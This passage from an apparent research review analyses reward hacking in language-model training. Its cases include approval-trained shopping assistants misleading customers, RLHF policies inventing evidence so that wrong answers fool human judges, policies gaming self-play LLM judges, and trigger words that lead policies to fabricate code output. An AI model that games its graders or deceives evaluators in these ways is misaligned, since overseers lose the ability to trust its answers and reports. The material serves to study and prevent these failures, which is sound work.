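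Post-training on average made models worse at saying whether a person or an AI had written a German text, even though probes could separate the two kinds of text well. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage of training, the answers got worse during supervised fine-tuning. A model's answers can therefore come to match its internal representations less closely without any reward for approval, though post-training can also make them match more closely.

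These problems affect the index much more than they affect Cramér's V, which compares the assistant's claims with facts in its prompt and doesn't require measuring what the assistant believes. The fall in V is therefore the stronger evidence that training weakened the link between what the assistant was told and what it reported.

### Did the reward for approval cause it?

The marketplace policies came from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same team. The researchers trained them on simulated approval. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, compared two conversations and chose the better one before learning whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. They also trained policies with hindsight, where the main difference was that the simulated customer learned the outcome before choosing.

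They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. Utility was −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

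| | Trained on immediate approval | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A satisfaction survey at the end of the conversation would have shown almost no difference between the assistants. The comparison is good evidence that, in this shop, the damage came from rewarding approval from customers who didn't yet know the facts.

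The effect was much smaller outside the shop. On separate hallucination tests, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 and the version trained on immediate approval averaged 0.43. The assistant seems mainly to have learned a way of selling products.

Training that rewards persuasion can also lead models to invent details. In an example from *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), one model trained to win over an audience vaguely mentioned "high-quality materials" in its sales pitch for a case. Another, trained by a different method, said the case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

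But a commercial incentive does not always increase lying. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studied customer-service agents. It used a neutral question to confirm that a model knew what the customer was owed, then gave the model a business reason to deny it. Fine-tuning for honesty reduced lying, but no reward that favoured the company increased lying beyond noise. One possible reason is that the simulated customers could catch a false claim by looking up the company's policy, while customers in the marketplace had no way to check.

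### When people judged the answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. The researchers trained one policy, based on Llama-2-7B, to answer questions from QuALITY. Each question is about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and, in this version, has two possible answers. The policy had to choose one and argue for it. They ran this experiment twice, with different reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They trained a second policy to write programs for APPS, a set of coding problems, and rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests.

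Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether a response came from the model before or after training.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward model | QuALITY, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
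| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong responses approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy than on programs from the untrained one, so they were not putting in less effort.

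We can also use these figures to estimate which responses gained approval. Each extra approval adds an error if the response is wrong and removes one if it is correct. If we treat correctness as constant, wrong responses account for half the sum of the rises in approval and errors, which is 10.8, 8.4 and about 14 percentage points in the three experiments. Correct responses account for the rest of the rise in approval, which is −4.8, 1.0 and about zero points.

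Nearly all the extra approval thus went to wrong responses, even though the starting error rates imply that evaluators initially rejected roughly a third or more of the correct ones. A change in style that raised approval equally for right and wrong responses would not produce this pattern.

After training, the policy's false arguments were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Its programs had fewer helper functions and were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them, and its evaluator could easily find the error.

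Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward. These policies became more accurate, and their wrong responses misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, but it doesn't show whether the flaws resemble those in ordinary RLHF.

### Passages too short to contain the answer

Other researchers later examined the code for this study and found that the QuALITY policy was rarely given enough of the passage to answer. The program cut each passage to about 480 tokens, a tenth of the average length. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged 88.6% of the shortened training passages insufficient to determine the answer. Neither reward model received any of the passage during reinforcement learning, so both scored the argument from only the question, the two options and the policy's response.

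When the reviewers reran the original setup, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Such a policy can gain reward only by improving its argument for an answer it would have given anyway.

The reviewers then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, had the policy reason before answering, and changed the reward model's prompt. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy went from 49% before reinforcement learning to 72% after.

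The missing text may not be the whole explanation. In the original setup, accuracy fell as reward rose, but when the reviewers withheld the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They don't count this as reward hacking because they reserve the term for cases where accuracy falls. This report uses a broader definition, which includes a policy that earns more reward without becoming more accurate.

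The re-examination was also limited, because the reviewers did not repeat the human evaluations and tested a repaired setup for only one of the three experiments. The task-specific reward model also lacked the passage, so its result is open to the same objection. The programming experiment had a milder version of this flaw, since its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The reviewers thought this might have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the result.

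The original team replied that it had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, to imitate human judges who don't have time to check a long source. It added that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that developers with less computing power than the largest labs may face the same limits. The team had not prompted or trained the policies to deceive people, and it still described the behaviour as unintended. It accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

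The reply's argument for using a grader that can't check the source is reasonable. Its argument is less convincing for a policy that can't see the source, because a developer who wanted correct answers would try to provide the text that contained them. The human evaluations are still good evidence that people found these policies' wrong answers more convincing, but for QuALITY they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the policy can find the answer.

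### What each side can see

A policy that has only a question, two options and a passage that omits the relevant part can do little better than guess. Training cannot teach it to find the answer, and a grader without the passage could not reliably reward the right choice. When neither the policy nor the grader can determine the right answer, training can teach the policy only which arguments sound convincing.

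In most of the QuALITY examples, the policy didn't know the answer, so they can't show it withholding what it knew. The marketplace failure was different because the policy had the fact in its prompt and only the customer lacked it. Training there led the policy to make claims that often contradicted the information it had.

Even the programming result doesn't establish that the policy knew its programs were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried to detect incorrect programs with a probe on the policy's activations. The probe worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own policy. The policy may not have represented its programs as wrong, or the probe may have missed the representation.

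Developers can check for missing information before training begins. They can give a capable model or a person exactly what the policy sees, ask for the correct answer, and then repeat the test with what the grader sees. If the correct answer can be found from the policy's information but not from the grader's, the setup resembles the marketplace, and honest answers may earn less reward than pleasing ones. If it can't be found from either, a rising reward cannot be evidence of better answers. An LLM judge with no reference answer can fail the second test even when it sees the whole question, because the problem may be too hard for it.

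## What does a judge measure when it has no reference answer?

A judge without a reference answer has to work out the correct answer itself or go by how correct a response looks. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to credit wrong answers. Adding the reference flipped up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with human graders. Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* makes the stronger claim that judges go by appearance even on problems they can solve, and that a policy trained on their verdicts learns to write wrong answers that look right.

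### The self-play loop

Zhou's main experiment used Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge on GSM8K. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The judge saw the question and one answer with its working, and gave a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 or more was a pass. Zhou then paired passing answers with failing answers to the same question and used DPO, the preference method described earlier, to train the policy to favour the passing ones.

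The held-out answer check covered 1,319 test questions. The judge was instructed in its prompt to solve the problem itself when it had no answer key, so a lack of instruction does not explain its mistakes.

Over three runs, the judge's average pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The starting pass rate follows from the policy's accuracy (0.209) and the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates (0.964 and 0.651):

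0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716.

So even before training, 72% of the answers that passed were wrong, and the judge–truth gap was 0.51. Training widened the gap to about 0.74. The error rates given earlier for this model, which showed its discrimination almost disappearing, come from the run with the least inflation. That is probably why the same calculation gives a final pass rate of 0.92 rather than 0.94.

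### How large can the gap get?

Because a pass rate can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy, and it reaches that limit only if the judge accepts everything. This bound follows from the definition of the gap, so no data could violate it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Experiments can measure how close a judge comes to the limit.

| Policy and task | Accuracy | Gap | Largest possible gap |
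|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K, after training | 0.159 | 0.635 | 0.841 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, after training | 0.299 | 0.609 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, after training | 0.331 | 0.620 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K, after training | 0.391 | 0.531 | 0.609 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, programming, untrained | 0.301 | 0.275 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard MATH problems, untrained | 0.637 | 0.086 | 0.363 |

The GSM8K figures use a subset of 128 test questions. Training took the 8-billion-parameter model to 93% of its limit, while the untrained policies in the last two rows, which could reason before answering, stayed far below theirs. A large gap requires both a policy that makes many mistakes and a judge that accepts them. Zhou therefore calculates a risk score by multiplying the judge's starting false-positive rate by the share of wrong answers. This score, which is the first term of the gap formula given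 earlier, correctly ranked the settings by severity. Llama-3.1-8B, which at first accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, showed less inflation than Qwen.

When the Qwen models could reason on GSM8K, their accuracy was 0.76 to 0.88 and the gap was only 0.086 to 0.125. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the gap was slightly negative.

### Did the judge's reward cause the inflation?

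Training on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 0.14 with no gain in accuracy. Zhou ran a control with the same data and algorithm but rewarded exact matches with the correct answer. This raised accuracy by 0.03 and changed the gap between pass rate and accuracy by less than 0.01, so the inflated pass rate came from optimizing against the judge.

The control also shows how little this policy could improve. Zhou turned off its reasoning and asked for a short structured reply with two fields, a final answer and a trace of the working. If the policy filled them in that order, it had to state an answer before calculating anything. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems when it can reason, but 21% in this format. Much like the QuALITY policy that never saw enough of the passage, this policy had few ways to earn reward except by making wrong answers more convincing.

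Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ran a similar experiment on GSM8K with reasoning allowed. Their policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote out a full solution. They then asked the same model whether the answer was correct and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a policy trained on the correct answers. A judge without a reference can evidently greatly improve a policy that is able to learn the task.

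When Rentschler and Roberts kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, so allowing the policy to reason had delayed the failure but not prevented it. The solutions became formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge was shown the correct answer in 10% of prompts, and declined only slightly when it was shown the answer in 1%.

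Self-play does not always inflate the judge's pass rate. Zhou repeated the self-play loop five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. The pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 in three runs, but ended no higher than it began in the other two, at 0.60 and 0.64. Accuracy stayed near 0.24 in all five.

The three inflated runs also produced longer responses, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. The wrong answers that fooled the Qwen judge, however, had become shorter. Zhou's evidence that the judge responded to substance rather than surface features is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Gemma.

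### Wrong answers that fool other judges

If the Qwen policy had learned a quirk of its own judge, exploiting it should not have worked on other models. Zhou tested this by having four others grade the same answers. The table gives the rates before and after training. The acceptance rates for correct answers are calculated from the published false-positive rates and discrimination.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Discrimination |
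|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 43.8% → 55.2% | 74.9% → 63.8% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

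Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although the policy had optimized against only one of them. Neat working with a wrong sum in it can look right to any model that reads the steps without redoing them. This could explain only part of Llama's decline in telling right answers from wrong ones, because more than half of that decline came from rejecting more correct answers.

Errors can also become more convincing simply because the policy is better. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another without reference answers. When judging mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. In their wrong answers, weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it.

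Responses that fool one judge can also fool others, even when the first judge reasons before giving its verdict. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy against a small judge that reasoned first. The policy learned to write deceptive responses that also earned high scores from two much larger models. One of them, GPT-4.1, preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's in about 90% of comparisons.

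### Why unanimous judges can still be wrong

Zhou also gives a theoretical argument against relying on several judges. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and the judges' remaining errors are independent. If three judges each accept a certain wrong answer with probability 0.9, all three accept it with probability 0.73. If the policy makes the answer plausible enough to raise each probability to 0.99, the probability that all three accept it rises to 0.97. Requiring more judges to agree slows this process but can't stop it. A majority vote is no better, because it accepts any answer that all the judges accept.

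Plausibility also makes the judges' mistakes coincide. If each judge accepts the more plausible half of the wrong answers with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1, any one judge accepts 50% of wrong answers. Three judges would all accept 12.5% of wrong answers if their errors were independent, but in this example they all accept 36.5%.

In Zhou's data, the three judges together accepted 581 wrong answers (55%) after training. If their errors had been independent, they would have accepted about 497 (47%), so correlation accounts for only eight percentage points. The panel failed mainly because each judge accepted too many wrong answers on its own. Llama alone would have accepted only slightly more than the panel did.

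Training with the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73% on the 128-question subset, with no change in accuracy. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Rentschler and Roberts also tried a panel, averaging the scores of four models, and accuracy still collapsed.

Larger panels have similar trouble on ordinary questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. The effective number of independent votes is

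k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. More judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. When the panel was unanimous it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if the errors had been independent. People disagree about many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate most among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

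A judge from another family can still help when no model is being trained against it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured a judge's value as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the policy's accuracy. Judges from a different family added the most value, and models checking their own answers added the least. By the same measure, the Qwen judge in Zhou's figures adds about 7 percentage points before training and about 1 point after. The Llama judge adds about 2 points after training, so changing families still helped, but only slightly.

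### Making the judge answer first

In Zhou's remedy, the judge writes its own answer before it uses the policy's, and accepts the response only if the two final answers match.

Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain still left its false-positive rate at 0.719 on the 128-question subset. Requiring it to write its own answer first lowered the rate to 0.012, or about one wrong answer accepted, even though the policy's response was still in the prompt. The same change raised Llama-3.1-8B's discrimination from 0.08 to 0.91. Hiding the response worked about as well. With the response hidden, Qwen3-4B accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones on the full test set.

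Under the remedy, the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has reached the same wrong answer itself. If the policy's response has no influence on the judge's solution, the false-positive rate can't exceed the judge's own error rate on the questions being graded. Qwen3-4B failed about 7% of the problems, which puts the limit near 0.07, or at most 0.09 if all its failures fell on questions the policy also got wrong. The actual rate with the remedy was lower because two wrong solutions to an arithmetic problem seldom end in the same number. On a yes-or-no question, any two wrong answers match, so the rate could reach the limit. The rate of 0.719 was far above even 0.09, so the judge's verdicts could not have come from independent solutions.

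Zhou attributes the improvement entirely to answering first, but extra computation may also have contributed. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the model that solved the problems in the Gemma experiment could reason and write up to 2,048 tokens. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary judge the same allowance.

The remedy also worked as a training reward. In three runs with the Qwen policy, the judge solved each problem without seeing the response, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, as expected from the exact-match control. In three Gemma runs with Qwen3-4B as the solver, the pass rate stayed within one item of true accuracy. Only two of these runs tested prevention, because the other used a random seed that had shown no inflation under the ordinary judge.

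### When the judge can't solve the problem

Programming was a harder test of the remedy. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, and hidden unit tests determined which were correct. Zhou then used best-of-n selection, with no training. Choosing the program the judge rated highest of the 16, instead of one at random, raised the share that passed the tests only from 0.27 to 0.29, while the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.59. The table shows the gap for the selected programs, with and without the judge first sketching its own solution.

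| Judge | Scores the program directly | Writes its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | not given | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-14B | not given | 0.225 |

The remedy slightly widened the gap for the smallest judge. Most of that judge's own solutions were wrong, and because the same model had written the programs it was judging, it probably repeated many of their mistakes. It may then have accepted a wrong program because the program agreed with its own wrong solution. The gap stayed above 0.2 even for the largest judge. A judge can't match programs the way it can match numbers, so it still has to decide whether its solution and the policy's are equivalent.

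The judge's instructions also mattered a great deal when it had no reference. Under a strict prompt, the share of selected programs that a Llama judge accepted was 0.11 lower than the share that were correct. Under a more lenient prompt, with the same pool of programs, the share accepted was 0.72 higher than the share correct.

A judge's agreement with human graders also depends on whether it can answer the question itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,200 responses to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, and separated the questions each judge could answer from those it could not. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels, where higher is better.

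| Reference shown to GPT-4o | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| A human-written answer | 0.59 | 0.67 |

In Krumdick and colleagues' study, using its own answer as a reference hardly helped GPT-4o judge responses to questions it had got wrong. It helped only a little on the other questions, much less than in Zhou's study. Zhou's judge had to reject any answer that didn't match its own, while GPT-4o could set its reference aside. Krumdick and colleagues also had people grade the whole response, so a matching final answer was not enough for a response to count as correct.

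If a judge solves a problem incorrectly, it can reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones. *Variation in Verification* found that judges often wrote their own solutions without being told to. On hard problems, 39.1% of the cases where they rejected a correct answer involved a mistake in the judge's own solution.

The remedy also depends on the judge and the policy making different mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. When a model solved a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. All six models were also more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, after adjustment for each model's leniency.

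Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. The model first identifies a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then looks for that detail without seeing either answer. The check reduced false acceptances by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that ignored the proposed answer.

A judge doesn't always need to be able to solve a problem to assess an answer to it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then checked them step by step. They judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) finds that better solvers are generally better judges, and that much of a capable model's preference for its own answers is justified. The harmful part of that preference occurs mostly on problems the judge solves badly.

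An essay or a piece of advice has no final answer to match. Developers can give the judge a good example as a reference, or use an opposing critic, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* proposes. *References Improve LLM Alignment* (2026) found that models improved more when they judged their own outputs with references than without them.

References can also mislead when many answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, showing a judge the original news article made its complaints about summaries more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge apparently began treating differences from the reference as errors.

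### Self-refinement

A similar failure had already appeared without any training. In self-refinement, a model revises its own writing using feedback from a judge, which is usually the same model. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays five times. The judge's scores rose well above those of human graders using the same rubric, who thought the last round had made the essays worse. The graders saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge's scores were still inflated, but the human ratings eventually rose too.

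The cause seems to differ from the one in Zhou's experiment. Pan and colleagues gave the essays to a second copy of the GPT-3.5 judge that had not seen the earlier drafts and feedback, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between judge and human scores was also clear only when writer and judge saw the same number of earlier drafts. The shared conversation had distorted the judge's scores, while the essays were no more convincing to a fresh reader. Starting each evaluation in a new conversation might therefore help with self-refinement, but it would not have helped in Zhou's experiment, where the wrong answers fooled fresh judges.

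Feedback from a poorly informed judge can be worse than none. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* had a model revise its responses to prompts with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. The first drafts met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that could not see the task, the revisions met 70%, while simply telling the model to revise raised the figure to 87%. Feedback from a judge that saw the request but not the requirements lowered the figure by nearly as much. Revised answers to factual questions were also worse than the originals when the judge saw the question but not the source material.

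The loop can also preserve a mistake the judge has approved. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds of checking and revision on the medical questions. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the judge's approval, while at most 6% had been corrected. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions to improve a judge's score. One change raised the score by echoing the judge's phrasing without adding anything of substance. The researchers had tuned that judge to 80% agreement with human labels on 15 examples, but its agreement was only 52% on the full set of 54.

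## Why does training find some grader errors and miss others?

The graders described so far make many mistakes, but policies have exploited only some of them. When Li and colleagues trained ten policies on the same problems against the same judge, only five collapsed onto responses that the judge wrongly accepted. Whether training finds an error depends partly on whether the policy can do anything to cause it.

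*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls a grader's error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. For example, a grader that accepts each wrong answer with probability 0.2 makes random errors, and a policy can't make them more likely by changing its wording. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on the question or on something in the response, such as a keyword. A policy can learn to produce the keyword and trigger the error more often.

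### Random errors mostly slow learning

Rad and colleagues show that, with random errors, the average weight of a correct response in the GRPO update exceeds that of a wrong one by

J / σ,

where J is the discrimination and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as J is positive, updates on average move probability from wrong answers to correct ones. Their model therefore predicts that random errors delay training without changing where it ends. At J = 0 the policy drifts, and below 0 it gets worse.

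Suppose a grader misjudges a quarter of correct answers and a quarter of wrong ones, so that J is 0.5. If the policy is right half the time, σ is 0.5 with or without the errors. The errors reduce the difference in weight between correct and wrong answers from 2 to 1, and learning takes about twice as long. If the policy is right only 10% of the time, the errors also raise σ from 0.30 to 0.46, and the difference falls to about a third of what it would be without them.

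Some policies have learned from rewards that were often wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics with PPO and flipped all the rewards on a random share of questions. With 40% of questions flipped, J is only 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. With 50% flipped, J is zero, and training failed.

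Lv and colleagues suggest that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for GRPO. Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of the weight on each answer. If this happens 40% of the time, the average weight is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times what it should be, so it still has the correct sign.

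### Exceptions to the tolerance

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems and flipped the test results for whole groups of responses. The model's average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the error-free result with up to 20% of groups flipped, stayed within about 2 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. They ran each setting only a few times, and their confidence interval at 20% allows a loss of 2.9 points.

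Flipping the rewards of individual responses lowered scores more than flipping those of whole groups. The best score averaged 0.900 without errors, 0.891 with 10% of groups flipped, and 0.864 with 10% of individual responses flipped. The comparison is tentative because Plesner and colleagues had only two runs with individual flips. The difference may be due to how GRPO calculates updates. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, flipping the whole group leaves eight equal rewards and no update. Flipping just one gives that response a weight of +2.65, so the update strongly reinforces an arbitrary wrong answer. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, and flipped whole questions because they thought individual flips would only slow convergence.

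Gupta and Joshi list further exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments with 30% of questions flipped, although J was still 0.4. In another study, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. That study used a KL penalty and omitted clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

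The Qwen results on MATH-500 may also make policies look more tolerant than they are. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a closely related model, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The same model could reproduce the rest of the problem text for 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, so it had probably seen many of them before. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help, and the gains mostly did not carry over to other model families.

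### One word that ruined training and one that did not

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors by adding them one at a time to a perfect checker. They trained two policies, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In two settings, the checker also accepted any response that contained a particular word. The table gives percent accuracy on new problems.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
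|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Both words guarantee the reward whatever the correct answer is, but they affected accuracy very differently. With "Certainly", the policies opened with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Accuracy improved until nearly every response earned the reward, then levelled off because there was little left to learn from. With "python", the policies wrote code they could not run and made up its output. In one example, the correct answer was 79.637 and the invented output was about −33.05.

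The grader's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the initial false-positive rate was very low. Egashira and colleagues also compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at first but led to worse policies, probably because it pushed the policies towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

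False negatives were much less harmful because a policy could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, almost no correct answer earned a reward at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy recovered.

### How a trigger's frequency and advantage interact

To explain why the two words had different effects, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. It is the average weight that responses containing the trigger would receive in the update if the grader were perfect. It is positive if those responses are correct more often than the rest, and negative if less often.

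They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Each phrase had appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's responses before training. They describe four of the runs in detail. The product column is calculated from their figures.

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |
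| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 68% |

Gupta and Joshi summarize the result as a rule that accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. The most damaging trigger does have the most negative product, but the rule does not rank the others correctly. The least damaging trigger has a slightly negative product, and the two with positive products did more damage.

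Egashira and colleagues treat the two factors separately. A trigger with a positive advantage spreads because correct answers tend to contain it, and training then levels off early. A trigger with a negative advantage competes with correct answers. If it is rare, the policy learns to answer correctly first and the trigger disappears. If it is common, the policy can learn to produce it for the reward before learning the task. With the trigger "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating its prompt instead of answering.

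The policy must also produce the trigger at least occasionally. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the trigger "python" during training, and it learned about as well as with a perfect checker. Training data can supply the missing behaviour. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, 1.2% of the example solutions used for fine-tuning contained hacks. Two of the six models trained on this data began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed.

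Whether a policy learns to exploit a trigger also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned the false reward only half the time, the policies did not exploit it, and training was close to normal. At 80%, Qwen at first headed for collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi say that the conditional advantage was too low at 50%, but that quantity comes from true correctness and does not depend on how often the checker errs. A likelier explanation is that a correct answer always earns the reward. Once the policy solves a problem more than half the time, solving it earns more reward on average than an exploit that works half the time. If so, an unreliable exploit should be most dangerous on problems the policy can rarely solve.

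### Wrong answers that work on only one question

A grader error can occur every time and still be of no use to the policy on other problems. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied programming problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass all the tests for their problem every time. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with these tests as the reward and compared it with a model trained with about 100 tests per problem.

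The smaller set of tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the two models' accuracy on new problems differed by 0.2 points, and Zhang's analysis makes a difference above 0.75 points unlikely. The share of false positives stayed level from the first training steps. Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives and confirmed that about 48% of the programs were wrong, so faulty extra tests don't fully explain the stable rate. The model produced the same kinds of wrong output before training.

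The errors did not spread, perhaps because a program that passes the wrong tests for one problem does not help with the next. An opening word, by contrast, can earn reward on every question, so each success makes the policy more likely to use it on the others. Exploits that work regardless of the right answer may be easier for a policy to learn than errors that depend on the details of one question. The main runs lasted 400 training steps, and the false positives did not grow when Zhang continued training to 800, though the models were small and the grader was a program.

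### Adding a known bonus to an LLM judge

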